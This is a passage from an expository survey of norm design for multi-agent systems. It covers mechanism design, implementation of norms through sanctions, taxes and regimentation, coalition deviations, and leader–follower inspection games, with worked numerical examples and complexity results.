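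This is a mild test, however. Ten cars with nine new norms each make about 90 replacements per round, spread over 89 games, so about one car in the population of 100 newly deviates from each norm. Morales and colleagues calculate that about half the cars would have to deviate to overturn "give way to the right", and that many never did.

A group that acts together could reach such a threshold on purpose. Suppose drivers can see better to their left, so a population earns 0.95 on average if it gives way to the left and 0.85 if it gives way to the right, while cars following different norms still earn 0.35 when they meet. Both norms are evolutionarily stable, because a car that deviates alone from either earns only 0.35. But if 46% of the cars switch from right to left at once, they earn slightly more than those that stay, and the rest will copy them. This switch would benefit everyone, but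 a coordinated switch might not if drivers had different interests.

The survival of a norm also does not show that it promotes anything the designer values. In the series of stopping rewards, the cars settled on some norms under which they all crashed and others under which none of them moved. A designer who scored only safety would give a perfect score to the norms under which no car moved.

When two agents share a resource, the norm that obliges both to keep it leaves both worse off than no norm. It passes the Nash test only on a tie, because an agent does equally well by complying or defecting when the other complies. The second line of Maynard Smith's condition settles the tie in the norm's favour, because an agent that meets a defector does better by complying than by defecting. The norm is therefore evolutionarily stable, while the even-handed norm is not, because it fails the Nash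 test.

Kuzmics (2014) studies pedestrians who each have a private preference about which side to pass on. "Always pass on the left" and "always pass on the right" are equilibria, but in some versions of the game the only evolutionarily stable equilibria are inefficient ones in which people sometimes bump into each other. Hwang, Naidu and Bowles (2017) show that unequal and inefficient conventions can persist for long periods without support from formal institutions. In their model this can happen when people reject a convention deliberately enough and the disadvantaged group is large enough compared with the elite. Group size probably matters because a large group seldom has enough people deviating at once.

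Morales and colleagues accept that their method serves the agents' goals and cannot find norms for a designer whose goal conflicts with those goals. They also say that the norms may stop being stable if the agents' preferences change after the search. They had already made the first point in 2017, when they wrote that cars will adopt norms that avoid collisions only as far as they do not want to collide. They presented this partly as an advantage, because a policy maker could use the method to predict whether a population will accept a given set of norms. For cases where the agents' goals and the designer's differ, both papers propose adding sanctions, which might stabilise a norm that the agents would otherwise abandon.

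## Mechanism design with norms and sanctions

When agents' goals differ from the designer's, and the designer adds sanctions for that reason, the problem is one that economists have studied since the 1960s. In mechanism design, they start with a desired outcome and work back to rules that produce it among self-interested agents whose preferences the designer may not know.

In the standard example, a seller auctions a painting and wants it to go to whoever values it most, but only the bidders know their own valuations. If the winner pays its own bid, everyone has a reason to bid less than the painting is worth to them, so someone who values it less may win. If the winner pays the second-highest bid instead, bidders do best by bidding their true valuations. A bidder who values the painting at 10 gains nothing by bidding 8 if the next bid is 7, because the price is 7 either way, and misses the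 chance to buy it for 9 if somebody else bids 9. The painting therefore goes to the bidder who values it most, even though the seller didn't know anyone's valuation.

A norm designer's rules are obligations, prohibitions and sanctions. Grossi and colleagues use the term "norm implementation problem" for the question of how to make agents comply with a given set of norms. They use "implementation" as economists do, meaning that rules implement a target if the equilibria of the game they create meet it.

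### Some good equilibrium, or only good ones

A game can have many equilibria, and some may not meet the designer's target. *Designing Equilibria in Concurrent Games with Social Welfare and Temporal Logic Constraints* (Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with two delivery robots on a three-by-two grid. Each robot shuttles between two opposite corners, which are two moves apart, and can pass through either of the two middle squares. A move costs 1 and reaching the next corner earns 3, so a robot averages half a point per move on either route. The designer does not want the robots to keep meeting in the same square. But any combination of shortest routes is an equilibrium, including those in which both robots always cross the same middle square at the same moment.

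Weak implementation requires at least one equilibrium that meets the target. In this example it requires nothing from the designer, because the robots could already use different squares. Strong implementation, which economists usually call full implementation, requires that an equilibrium exists and that every equilibrium meets the target.

The designer can achieve this with small rewards. If one robot earns 1 extra whenever it crosses the upper middle square, and the other whenever it crosses the lower one, each averages 1 per move using its own square and 0.5 using the other. The robots then settle on different squares in every equilibrium. Rewarding only one robot would not be enough, because the other would still have no reason to avoid its partner's square.

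A designer who settles for weak implementation needs a way to steer agents to the good equilibrium. The Nash test for normative system games has the same weakness, since it only requires universal compliance to be one of the equilibria.

### Maskin's condition

In a paper that circulated from 1977, the economist Eric Maskin found a condition that every fully implementable target must satisfy. A target in his sense can depend on what the agents prefer, so it lists the acceptable outcomes for each combination of preferences. Write f(R) for the acceptable outcomes when the agents' preferences are R. The target is monotonic if the following holds for any outcome a in f(R) and any other combination of preferences R':

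If, for every outcome b, every agent that ranked a at least as high as b under R still does so under R', then a is in f(R').

In other words, an acceptable outcome stays acceptable unless it falls behind something in somebody's ranking.

Some reasonable targets fail this test. Suppose seven firms share a loading yard that can open in the morning, the afternoon or the evening, and the designer wants the slot that most firms rank first. Three firms favour the morning, two the afternoon and two the evening, so the target is the morning. The other four firms all rank the morning last. If the two evening firms now rank the afternoon first and the evening second, the afternoon has four supporters and becomes the target. Yet the morning has not fallen in anyone's ranking, because those two firms already ranked it last, so the target is not monotonic.

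No set of rules can fully implement it. Rules that worked for the original preferences would have an equilibrium that leads to the morning slot, meaning that no firm could get a slot it likes better by changing only its own strategy. After the two firms change their minds, each firm still likes the morning at least as much as every slot it could reach on its own, so the same strategies are still an equilibrium and still lead to the morning, which is now the wrong slot.

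Maskin also showed that with three or more agents, monotonicity is sufficient if the target accepts every outcome that all agents, or all but one, rank first. Both conditions hold for the target that accepts an outcome unless there is another outcome that every agent prefers to it.

Norm designers often have a target, such as equal wealth, that does not depend on the agents' preferences. Such a target is automatically monotonic, so the designer of the tax system already meets Maskin's condition. The difficulty is that taxpayers can evade, whereas the theorem assumes that agents stay within the rules.

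### Ways to implement a norm

Grossi and colleagues take the norm as given and treat its implementation as a change to the game tree. They distinguish the following changes.

| Method | Change to the game |
|---|---|
| **Regimentation** | The designer deletes the forbidden move |
| **Retarded precondition** | The agent may try the move, but it counts only if the result is acceptable |
| **Perfect enforcement** | Payoffs change automatically, so that some legal outcome is worth more than any violation |
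| **Enforcers** | Another agent moves after the violation and chooses whether to punish it |
| **Norm change** | The designer redefines what counts as a violation, and existing enforcement does the rest |

Retarded preconditions are useful when nobody can tell beforehand whether an action will cause harm. Suppose the rules forbid rolling a six. Regimentation would have to ban rolling the die, while a retarded precondition lets the agent roll and cancels the roll if a six comes up. Databases can treat updates the same way, accepting them unless someone else changed the same data in the meantime.

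Changing a norm can let a designer avoid building a new enforcement mechanism. For example, if inspectors already fine passengers without a valid ticket, a railway can keep bicycles off rush-hour trains by declaring tickets invalid for passengers with bicycles.

Since enforcers may neglect their duty, the designer needs norms for them too, and someone to enforce those. According to Grossi and colleagues, this regress ends only at a level where the designer can regiment the norms or enforce them automatically. They also report Guido Boella and Leendert van der Torre's argument that it can end with enforcers that control one another, as long as those enforcers do not cooperate.

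Larger sanctions are not always better. Grossi and colleagues warn that a very high sanction may leave nothing to deter the next violation. For example, a taxpayer who has already lost everything to a fine has nothing left to lose by evading again.

### Sanctions that change the facts

*Verifying Normative Behaviour via Normative Mechanism Design* (Bulling and Dastani, 2011) combines norms, sanctions and the agents' preferences in one formal model. The environment is a set of states, each a list of the facts that hold in it. The agents act simultaneously, and their combined actions determine the next state. A run is the infinite sequence of states that results. Agents choose their actions based only on the current state, so they cannot react to earlier ones.

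Norms consist of two kinds of rule. A counts-as rule declares that certain facts amount to a violation. For example, a parked car and no payment count as a parking violation. A sanction rule states what follows from the violation, such as a fine of 50 euros, which is also a fact. To apply the norms, the designer works out the violations in every state and then adds or removes facts as the sanction rules require.

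Each agent has a ranked list of wishes about the run, written in Linear Temporal Logic, a formal language with operators such as "eventually" and "always". Each wish has a utility, and the agent receives the utility of the highest-ranked wish that the run fulfils. A driver might assign 2 to parking without ever getting a fine, 1 to never getting a fine, and 0 to anything else. A fine deters this driver but would not deter one whose list mentioned only parking.

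The designer's target assigns a formula to each combination of preferences the designer considers possible. A set of norms implements the target if, for each combination, every Nash equilibrium under the norms produces a run that satisfies the formula. This is slightly weaker than full implementation because it also allows norms under which the game has no equilibrium. Gutierrez and colleagues exclude this case by requiring at least one equilibrium.

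### The example with two machines

Bulling and Dastani's example is abstract, but it can describe two machines that overload the power supply if they run together. Two agents each show heads or tails. If both show heads, neither machine runs. If both show tails, machine 1 runs. If they show different sides, both machines run. The system then resets and the agents choose again. The designer wants to prevent the machines from ever running at the same time, whatever the agents prefer.

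The designer considers two combinations of preferences possible. In case A, agent 1 wants both machines to run together at some point, and agent 2 wants machine 2 to run at some point. In case B, agent 1 wants machine 1 never to run, and agent 2 wants at least one machine to run at some point, but never both together. An agent receives 1 if it gets what it wants and 0 if not.

Running both machines at once violates the norm, and the sanction switches machine 1 off. The table shows the payoffs that follow from Bulling and Dastani's definitions, with agent 1's payoff first and the Nash equilibria in bold.

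| Agents show | Machines that run without the norm | A, no norm | A, norm | B, no norm | B, norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | None | 0, 0 | **0, 0** | **1, 0** | **1, 0** |
| Heads, tails | Both | **1, 1** | −1, −1 | **0, 0** | −1, −1 |
| Tails, heads | Both | **1, 1** | −1, −1 | 0, 0 | −1, −1 |
| Tails, tails | Machine 1 | 0, 0 | **0, 0** | **0, 1** | **0, 1** |

Without the norm, every equilibrium in case A overloads the supply, so the target fails even the weak test. Case B has two good equilibria and one bad one, in which neither agent gets what it wants but neither can do better by acting alone. With the norm, the agents show the same side in every equilibrium of both cases and the machines never run together, so the norm implements the target.

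The payoffs of −1 show that the sanction unexpectedly works as regimentation. Once it has altered the state in which both machines run, that state no longer exists. The model allows a combination of actions only if its direct effect is one of the remaining states, so the agents can no longer show different sides, and the definition gives both of them −1 for trying.

Suppose that the combination stayed possible and the sanction actually switched machine 1 off, leaving machine 2 running. An independent calculation shows that the target would still hold in every equilibrium and that the agents would do better. In case A, agent 2 would get 1 instead of 0. In case B, both agents would get 1, whereas only one does under the published norm.

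In this model, a norm may change any fact that the agents care about. Bulling and Dastani acknowledge that norms can therefore steer agents almost arbitrarily, and they suggest limiting which facts norms can change. A city, for example, can fine drivers but cannot remove their need to run an errand.

### The cost of checking every equilibrium

Bulling and Dastani prove that checking norms and finding them are both above NP in the polynomial hierarchy, a sequence of complexity classes whose first level contains NP. Checking a given set of norms requires confirming that, for every combination of strategies, either the outcome meets the target or some agent would do better by switching strategies. This condition has the form "for every … there is …", which puts the problem on the second level. Finding suitable norms adds another "there is" at the front and moves the problem to the third level.

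Finding a Nash implementation in a normative system game is only NP-complete, because it requires checking just the case where everyone complies. The extra difficulty comes from asking about all equilibria.

*Norm-based mechanism design* (Bulling and Dastani, 2016) is a longer treatment that places the problems on the same two levels and points out that related problems are about as hard. It also proposes a programming language for specifying such environments, so that a designer can analyse the program that will run.

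### Switching off moves

Some games have no equilibrium that a designer could select or improve. *Enforcing Equilibria in Multi-Agent Systems* (Perelli, 2019) looks for restrictions that create a good equilibrium or remove the bad ones. It calls this normative synthesis. A norm in this model is a small program that monitors the run and switches off some of the agents' commands at each step. Agents cannot disobey the norm, so this is a form of regimentation, but the restrictions can change over time.

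In his example, two agents share files through a server. At each step, an agent can upload a piece of its own file, and the other agent downloads that piece one step later. Each agent wants to keep downloading forever. The designer wants them never to download at the same time, because that would overload the system.

If both agents always upload, both get what they want, and this is an equilibrium, but the downloads coincide. Taking turns is also an equilibrium, so weak implementation needs no norm. For full implementation, Perelli's norm switches off agent 1's upload command at odd steps and agent 2's at even steps, so the downloads can never coincide.

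Under this norm, neither agent ever uploading is still an equilibrium, because uploading does not help an agent unless the other responds. Nobody downloads, so the designer's condition holds. As with the robots that stay parked, the objective leaves out something the designer presumably wants. Adding "both agents keep downloading" to the objective would rule this equilibrium out, but the norm would then also have to switch off the option of not uploading.

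Perelli proves that if a norm may switch off any command, it can always create an equilibrium. The norm leaves each agent exactly one command at every step, so no agent can gain by deviating. We can therefore conclude little from this result about agents that still have choices. The problem is harder when the norm may switch off only certain commands. Perelli solves it by treating the norm as an extra player that moves before the agents at every step, and then searching for a good strategy for that player.

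He considers two kinds of cost. With a one-off cost, the designer pays once for the ability to switch off a command, as a railway pays for a gate. The method tries the possible sets of commands in order of increasing cost and stops at the first set that works. With a repeated cost, each use consumes energy from a store that a generator refills. Suppose the file-sharing norm blocks one upload at every step and each block uses 3 units of energy. If the generator supplies 2 units per step and the store holds 10, a full store lasts for seven steps. A generator that supplied 3 units per step could keep the norm going.

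But in Perelli's model the store starts empty, so the norm cannot block anything at the first step. Both agents may upload at that step, and their downloads coincide once. Even with a strong generator, the designer would have to change the condition from "never" to "never after the start".

### Taxes and rewards

A designer can change the cost of moves instead of removing them. *Incentive Engineering for Concurrent Games* (Hyland, Gutierrez and Wooldridge, 2023) builds on earlier work by Wooldridge and colleagues on Boolean games. In these games, each agent chooses once whether to make certain statements true or false, and wants a logical formula to come out true. The designer may tax these choices. Agents care about their goal first and costs second, so a tax can influence how an agent reaches its goal but cannot make it give up the goal.

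Hyland and colleagues extend this to concurrent games, which go on forever and in which all agents move at the same time. If C is an agent's long-run average cost and c* is the highest cost it could incur, its utility is

1 + c* − C if it achieves its goal, and −C if it does not.

If c* is 5, success at the highest possible cost is worth 1 and failure at no cost is worth 0. Raising the tax also raises c*, so success is always better than failure.

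Suppose a courier robot has to keep delivering parcels and can go through a corridor at a cost of 1 or across a yard at a cost of 2. A tax of 1.5 on the corridor raises its cost to 2.5, so the robot crosses the yard instead. If the corridor were the only route, no tax would keep the robot out of it.

A static tax charges the same amount whenever an agent takes the same action in the same state. A dynamic tax can depend on what happened before, and Hyland and colleagues prove that dynamic taxes can achieve more. Suppose the designer wants the courier to alternate between the two routes. A static tax of 1 on the corridor makes both routes cost 2, so alternating is only one of many best plans, and the tax implements the target weakly. Any other static tax makes one route strictly cheaper, which the courier then always takes. A dynamic tax of 3 on whichever route the courier used last makes a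 repeated trip cost at least 4, while alternating costs 1.5 on average. Every best plan then settles into alternation, so the dynamic tax implements the target fully.

When an agent's costs are averaged over an endless run, a one-time tax, however large, adds nothing to the average. A static tax therefore cannot deter a single violation, but a dynamic scheme can, by charging the violator more at every step from then on.

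Gutierrez and colleagues use rewards from a limited budget instead of taxes, and their agents want only to maximise an average payoff. This makes the designer's problem easier, as the table shows. PSPACE problems can be solved with a moderate amount of memory, though perhaps not quickly. The running time for 2EXPTIME problems can grow like 2^(2^n), which is already about 18 billion billion steps for an input of size 6. 3EXPTIME adds another exponent.

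| Model | Agents pursue | Some equilibrium meets the target | Every equilibrium meets the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bulling and Dastani: norms and sanctions** | Ranked lists of wishes | Not studied in 2011 | Third level of the polynomial hierarchy |
| **Perelli: switching off certain commands** | One logical goal each | 2EXPTIME-complete | Solvable in 3EXPTIME |
| **Gutierrez and colleagues: rewards** | Average payoff | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |

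The models measure input size differently, so the rows are only roughly comparable. In *Designing Equilibria* (final version December 2024), Gutierrez and colleagues also study a simpler class of targets, which require that if some things keep happening, others must too. For these targets, weak implementation is only NP-complete, and strong implementation is on the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. *A Graph-Theoretical Perspective on Law Design for Multiagent Systems* (2025) reports that the known complexity of designing laws ranges from NP-complete to beyond EXPTIME, depending on the model.

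These results explain the interest in approximate methods. In *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), agents learn simultaneously, without a model of their environment, and aim for a combination of strategies from which no agent can gain much by deviating. The method can find an equilibrium, but it cannot rule out every candidate, which may be necessary to prove that no suitable equilibrium exists. Learning alone also could not establish full implementation, which is a claim about all equilibria.

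### Where norm design leaves the textbook

In the textbook, what counts as a good outcome usually depends on what the agents want, as with the painting. A norm designer instead scores outcomes by a value such as equality or safety, and the norm may leave the agents worse off. In case A of the machine example, both agents get 1 without the norm and 0 with it, but the norm fully succeeds by the designer's standard.

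A designer can make welfare part of the target. Gutierrez and colleagues consider designers who also want a high total payoff, or a high payoff for the worst-off agent. *The Complexity of Pure Strategy Relevant Equilibria in Concurrent Games* (2025) studies the related question of whether a game has an equilibrium in which at least a given number of agents achieve their goals. A designer could check this both before and after adding a norm.

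Textbook mechanisms also determine the outcome once the agents have made their choices. In an auction, for example, the auctioneer hands over the painting and collects the money. A tax authority with the same control would set everyone's final wealth directly. Norm designers often control only penalties, which are limited by factors such as the violator's wealth, the designer's budget or the strength of the agent's goal. In the tax model, such limits left risk-neutral agents with no reason to pay.

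Finally, the taxes in Hyland and colleagues depend on the state and on every agent's action, so the designer has to observe both. In practice, the designer may miss a violation, or see the damage but not who caused it.

Suppose four robots share a cold store, and a sensor shows whether the door was left open overnight but not which robots left it open. Leaving the door open saves a robot 2. The designer fines all four robots 3 each if the door is open. When the other three close it, a robot gets 2 − 3 = −1 by leaving it open and 0 by closing it, so universal compliance is an equilibrium. But if the others leave the door open, a robot pays the fine whatever it does. It gets −1 by leaving the door open and −3 by closing it, so universal violation is also an equilibrium. The collective fine therefore achieves weak implementation but not full implementation. If a camera identified the culprits,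 fining only them 3 each would achieve both.

### What the designer has to know

Perelli, Hyland and colleagues, and Gutierrez and colleagues all assume that the agents' goals or payoffs are known, which may not hold in practice. The operator of a trading platform, for example, does not know the goals of programs that other companies wrote, and those companies may have reasons to hide them.

Asking the agents may not help, because they may gain by lying. The courier's owner could falsely claim that deliveries are possible only through the corridor, and a designer who believed this would conclude that a tax is pointless and drop it.

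Mechanism designers have two replies. The first is to choose rules that make honesty each agent's best strategy, as in the auction. This works well when agents care about money and the designer can charge them, but it rarely works without such limits on preferences. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved that if a rule can produce three or more outcomes and agents may rank these in any order, honesty is always the best strategy only if one agent dictates the result. The second reply, Maskin's approach, lets agents report on one another, so that a lone liar's report conflicts with the others. But it assumes that the agents know one another's preferences, which is plausible in a village and much less so on a trading platform.

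The other reply is to choose norms that work for a whole range of preferences, as Bulling and Dastani's definition requires. Their designer does not need to know whether case A or case B is true, because the norm works in both. Suppose, similarly, that a violation is worth between 1 and 3 to an agent and that the authority detects half of all violations. A fine slightly above 6 deters every risk-neutral agent in that range. The drawback is that the norm must suit even the most tempted agent. If one agent in a thousand gains 50 from a violation, the fine has to exceed 100, which may be more than the agents own. The designer can then accept that this agent will violate the norm, and check whether the target is still met.

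This second reply seems better for most norm designers, because the reporting approach needs either payments or agents that know one another well. But the designer must still decide which preferences are possible, and a norm that works for all of those may fail for one the designer left out.

### Groups that deviate together

In a Nash equilibrium, no agent gains by deviating alone, but drivers, traders and taxpayers can talk to one another and deviate together. Suppose ten boats could fish in a closed area, where a day's catch is worth 2. One patrol vessel can stop one boat a day, and the fine is 5. A boat that goes alone is certain to be caught and gets 2 − 5 = −3, so it is an equilibrium for all ten to stay away. If three boats go together, each has a one in three chance of a fine and gets 2 − 5/3 ≈ 0.33 on average. If all ten go, each gets 1.5 on average. None would gain by staying at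 home, so this is an equilibrium too.

A designer can require more than a Nash equilibrium. In a strong Nash equilibrium, which Robert Aumann introduced in 1959, no group can change its strategies so that all its members gain. Universal compliance is a strong Nash equilibrium if the designer sends four patrol vessels or raises the fine to 20, because even ten boats that break the norm together then get 0 on average. The designer never collects the higher fine if everybody complies, but the boats must be able to pay it.

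Joint action can also help the designer. When all four robots leave the cold store open, each gets −1, but each would get 0 if they all started closing it. Robots that can coordinate would therefore abandon this bad equilibrium, and only universal compliance is a strong Nash equilibrium.

But strong Nash equilibria often do not exist. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players who both defect would both do better by switching to cooperation together, and in every other outcome at least one player gains by defecting alone. A designer who insisted on strong equilibria could not predict an outcome for such a game without changing it.

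Research on norm design has mostly left the problem of groups breaking norms together to future work. Perelli suggests synthesising norms for equilibria that withstand deviations by groups. Bulling and Dastani propose assuming that only some of the agents behave rationally and checking whether the target holds whatever the others do. Until such methods exist, a designer can at least calculate what the most likely groups, such as boats from one harbour or programs from one company, would gain by breaking the norm together.

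## The designer as leader, the agents as followers

A designer usually announces the norms before the agents act, so the agents know the fines and inspection rates when they choose what to do. Game theorists call this a leader–follower game, or a Stackelberg game after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who in 1934 analysed a firm that fixes its output before its rival does. The leader commits to a move, and the followers observe it and play their best responses. An ordinary leader picks a strategy in a game whose rules it cannot change. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes mechanism design as the limiting case in which the leader chooses the game itself. A norm designer does some of both, because setting an inspection rate is choosing a strategy and setting a fine changes the game's payoffs.

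### A problem with two levels

Write Algn(N, σ, v) for the alignment score when the agents use the strategies σ under the normative system N. A designer who assumes fixed behaviour σ₀ solves

maximise Algn(N, σ₀, v) over N

A designer who expects the agents to adapt solves

maximise Algn(N, σ, v) over N, subject to σ ∈ E(N)

where E(N) is the set of equilibria of the game that N creates. With a single agent, E(N) contains its best responses to N. In the first problem, every candidate meets the same behaviour. In the second, each candidate brings its own, and the designer cannot score N before working out how the agents respond to it. Mathematicians call this bilevel optimisation, with the designer's choice on the upper level and the agents' choices on the lower one.

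An inspection example shows how much the two answers can differ. An agent gains 2 by violating a norm, and the violation costs the designer 20. An inspection costs the designer 4, so inspecting with probability q costs 4q on average. A violator who is inspected pays the designer a fine of 10. Each cell lists the agent's payoff first and the designer's second.

| | Designer does not inspect | Designer inspects |
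|---|---|---|
| **Agent complies** | 0, 0 | 0, −4 |
| **Agent violates** | 2, −20 | −8, −14 |

If the designer assumes that the agent always obeys, inspection seems a waste of money, so the designer never inspects (q = 0) and expects a payoff of 0. But the agent violates, and the designer gets −20. If the designer instead assumes that the agent always violates, each inspection seems to earn a fine of 10 for a cost of 4, so the designer always inspects and expects −14. The agent in fact complies, and the designer gets −4, which is better than expected but not the best available.

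The two-level problem takes the agent's response into account. Violating the norm is worth 2 − 10q to the agent, so it complies when q is above 0.2. This is the deterrence condition from the tax example in another form.

| Inspection rate q | The agent's response | Designer's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | Violates | −20 |
| **0.1** | Violates | −19.4 |
| **0.19** | Violates | −18.86 |
| **0.21** | Complies | −0.84 |
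| **0.5** | Complies | −2 |
| **1** | Complies | −4 |

The designer's best inspection rate is just above 0.2, which gives a payoff of about −0.8. Slightly below 0.2, the payoff drops by 18. A designer who is unsure of the agent's gain should therefore inspect a little more often than the calculated rate. Inspecting at a rate of 0.31 instead of 0.2 lowers the payoff by only 0.44 and deters an agent that gains 3 from a violation.

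### Why commitment helps

Suppose the agent cannot observe the inspection rate, so both sides in effect move at once. No combination of definite choices is stable. If the agent complies, the designer saves 4 by not inspecting. If the designer does not inspect, the agent violates, and inspection becomes profitable. In the only equilibrium, both choose at random. The agent violates with probability 0.4, so the average fine per inspection, 0.4 × 10, equals the cost of inspecting. The designer inspects with probability 0.2, which leaves the agent indifferent between complying and violating. Since fines cover the cost of inspections on average, the designer's expected payoff is just the expected loss from violations, −0.4 × 20 = −8.

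Commitment raises the inspection rate only slightly above the 0.2 of this equilibrium, yet violations fall from 40% to zero. Without commitment, the designer inspects only if it benefits from doing so, which requires agents to violate often enough. A designer who has committed inspects even when everyone complies. The agent gets 0 on average in both cases, so the designer gains 7.2 without making the agent worse off.

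Von Stengel and Zamir (2010) prove in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* that, in two-player games, a leader's equilibrium payoffs are at least as high as those it could get in a Nash or correlated equilibrium of the same game. The intuition is that the leader can always commit to the strategy it would have used anyway, and the follower's old strategy is still a best response to it.

Commitment works only if the agent believes it. Once the agent complies, every inspection wastes 4, so the designer has a reason to skip it. An agent that foresees this will ignore the announcement unless it can check that the designer follows through. The designer can respond by publishing the program that selects inspections at random, or by paying an outside inspector a fixed fee in advance. Even then, agents need time to verify a random schedule. A designer who honestly inspects each day with probability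 0.2 will carry out no inspections in ten days about 11% of the time, so ten days without an inspection do not prove that the announcement was false.

### When the designer moves last

A designer may do better by waiting until the agent has acted. Suppose the damage from a violation is visible, so the designer can see it before deciding whether to investigate. Investigating a violation costs 4 and brings in 10, so the designer will do it. The agent foresees this and complies, and the designer gets 0, which is better than the −0.8 from leading.

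The advantage can disappear when many agents act together. If the designer sees only the share of agents that violate and must inspect all or none of them, a coordinated group can keep that share just below 40%. Inspecting everyone would then leave the designer worse off than inspecting no one, so the designer inspects no one and gets a payoff of almost −8 per agent.

Leshem and Tabbach, in *Commitment versus Flexibility*, compare an enforcer that commits first with one that adjusts its effort to the violations that occur. They find that committing is not always in the enforcer's interest, and that its value depends on how strongly each side responds to a change in the other's strategy. This does not conflict with von Stengel and Zamir's result, which compares leading with moving simultaneously rather than with moving last.

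In a series of papers that began in 2003, Guido Boella and Leendert van der Torre also let the authority respond, by modelling the normative system as a player with beliefs, desires and goals. An agent under an obligation forecasts whether the system will count its action as a violation and whether it will then impose the sanction. Both depend on the system's goals, so an agent can violate safely if the system would lose more than it gains by punishing. In the inspection example, the designer gains 6 by punishing a visible violation, so the threat is credible. If the fine went to somebody else, the designer would lose 4 by punishing, and the agent would violate.

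The leader–follower model therefore suits an operator that can commit in advance to how it will enforce its norms, for example by enforcing them through published code. Boella and van der Torre's model suits an authority that decides case by case, as most police forces and tax offices do.

### Optimistic and pessimistic designers

At an inspection rate of exactly 0.2, the agent is indifferent between complying and violating. The designer gets −0.8 if the agent complies and −18.8 if it violates, so the solution depends on how the agent breaks the tie. An optimistic designer assumes that followers choose the response that suits the designer best, and a pessimistic one assumes that they choose the worst:

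optimistic: max over N of [ max over σ ∈ E(N) of Algn(N, σ, v) ]

pessimistic: sup over N of [ min over σ ∈ E(N) of Algn(N, σ, v) ]

Economists call the optimistic solution the strong Stackelberg equilibrium and the pessimistic one the weak Stackelberg equilibrium. The pessimistic formula uses "sup" (supremum, the lowest ceiling on the achievable scores) instead of "max" because there may be no best choice. In the inspection example, a pessimistic designer wants a rate above 0.2 but as close to it as possible, and any such rate can always be lowered slightly. The payoff approaches −0.8 without reaching it. In practice the designer accepts a payoff slightly below −0.8, and a rate of 0.2025 gives a loss of 0.01.

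The tax model has a similar tie between paying and evading at the highest detection probability and fine that Montes and Sierra allow. An optimistic designer could choose those settings and assume that all 200 agents pay, which gives the simplified equality system its score of 0.97. If they all evaded instead, the score would be about 0.5. A pessimistic designer cannot break the tie by raising the fine slightly, because it is already at its maximum.

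With several followers, an optimistic and a pessimistic designer can expect very different outcomes even without an exact tie, because the followers' game may have several equilibria. For example, the collective fine on the four cold-store robots allows a good equilibrium and a bad one, and raising the fine does not remove the bad one. Suppose the designer loses 20 if the door is left open, does not receive the fines, and can pay 1 for a camera that identifies culprits. An optimistic designer chooses the collective fine and expects 0, but may end up with −20. A pessimistic designer buys the camera and gets −1 for certain.

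A pessimistic designer wants a good result in every equilibrium, as in full implementation, but measures how good the result is, not only whether it meets a target. In *Computing a Pessimistic Leader-Follower Equilibrium with Multiple Followers*, Coniglio, Gatti and Marchesi (2018) use the leader's best and worst equilibria to bound what the leader may get when nobody knows which equilibrium the followers will reach. They do not claim that real followers would agree on either one. The lower bound is more useful for a norm that protects people from harm.

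### How hard the best commitment is to compute

In 2006, Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm showed that a computer can quickly find the best commitment when there is one follower whose payoffs are known. For each of the follower's actions, the method finds the leader's best commitment among those that make that action a best response. Each step is a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently.

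The inspection example needs two such steps:

- To make compliance a best response, q must be at least 0.2. The designer's payoff is then −4q, which is highest at q = 0.2, where it is −0.8.
- To make violation a best response, q must be at most 0.2. The designer's payoff is then −20 + 6q, which is also highest at q = 0.2, where it is −18.8.

The better of the two is −0.8, so the designer commits to q = 0.2. This is the optimistic solution, because the method assumes that agents comply when they are indifferent between complying and not.

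Coniglio and colleagues summarise what happens when the followers also respond to one another and reach a Nash equilibrium among themselves:

| Followers | Optimistic version | Pessimistic version |
|---|---|---|
| **One** | Fast | Fast |
| **Two, each choosing a definite action** | Fast | NP-hard |
| **Three or more, each choosing a definite action** | Fast | NP-hard, even to approximate |
| **Two or more, who may choose at random** | NP-hard, even to approximate | NP-hard, even to approximate |

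An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as the NP-complete problems described earlier. "Even to approximate" means that no fast algorithm can guarantee a result within any reasonable factor of the best one, unless every NP problem has a fast algorithm.

The entries marked "fast" are less encouraging than they look because running time is measured against the size of the full payoff table, which has a cell for every combination of actions. For the 200 taxpayers, that means 2^200 cells for every choice the designer could make. Some games have a shorter description. In a polymatrix game, each pair of players plays its own small game, and a player's payoff is the sum over its pairs. According to *Computing the Strategy to Commit to in Polymatrix Games (Extended Version)* (2018), both versions are still hard to approximate in polymatrix games, even with two followers. The paper identifies two subclasses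 of these games in which both are fast for any fixed number of followers.

Conitzer and Sandholm proved that the problem becomes NP-hard even with one follower if the leader knows only the probabilities of the follower's possible types, such as honest, tempted and reckless. The number of type combinations also grows exponentially with the number of followers, so ten followers with three possible types each have 3^10 = 59,049 combinations. *Learning to Play Multi-Follower Bayesian Stackelberg Games* (2025) studies a leader who must also learn the probabilities over many rounds, by observing either the followers' types or only their actions.

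Designers can also commit to payments that depend on the outcome, which is closer to how fines work. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2024), in *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-conditional Utility Transfers*, find that the optimal commitment can be computed efficiently in some versions of the problem and is NP-hard to compute in others.

In the inspection example, such payments save money only if the fine is smaller than the cost of an inspection, which is 4. Suppose the designer rewards each agent that an inspector finds complying. With a fine of 10, the reward only adds to the cost, because an inspection rate of 0.2 is already enough and cheap. But suppose agents cannot afford a fine above 3. Without a reward, the designer has to inspect two thirds of the time, at a cost of 2.67. With a reward of 7, an inspected agent is again 10 better off by complying, so a rate of 0.2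 is enough and the designer pays 0.2 × (4 + 7) = 2.20.

### Followers that learn

The game for 200 taxpayers over ten steps is too large to write out, but simulated agents can learn to play it. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and gradually favours those that earn more. The direct way to solve the two-level problem is to train a new set of agents for every candidate normative system and score the behaviour they learn. Montes and Sierra's search may test up to 100 × 500 = 50,000 candidates. If training took ten minutes per candidate, one computer would need almost a year.

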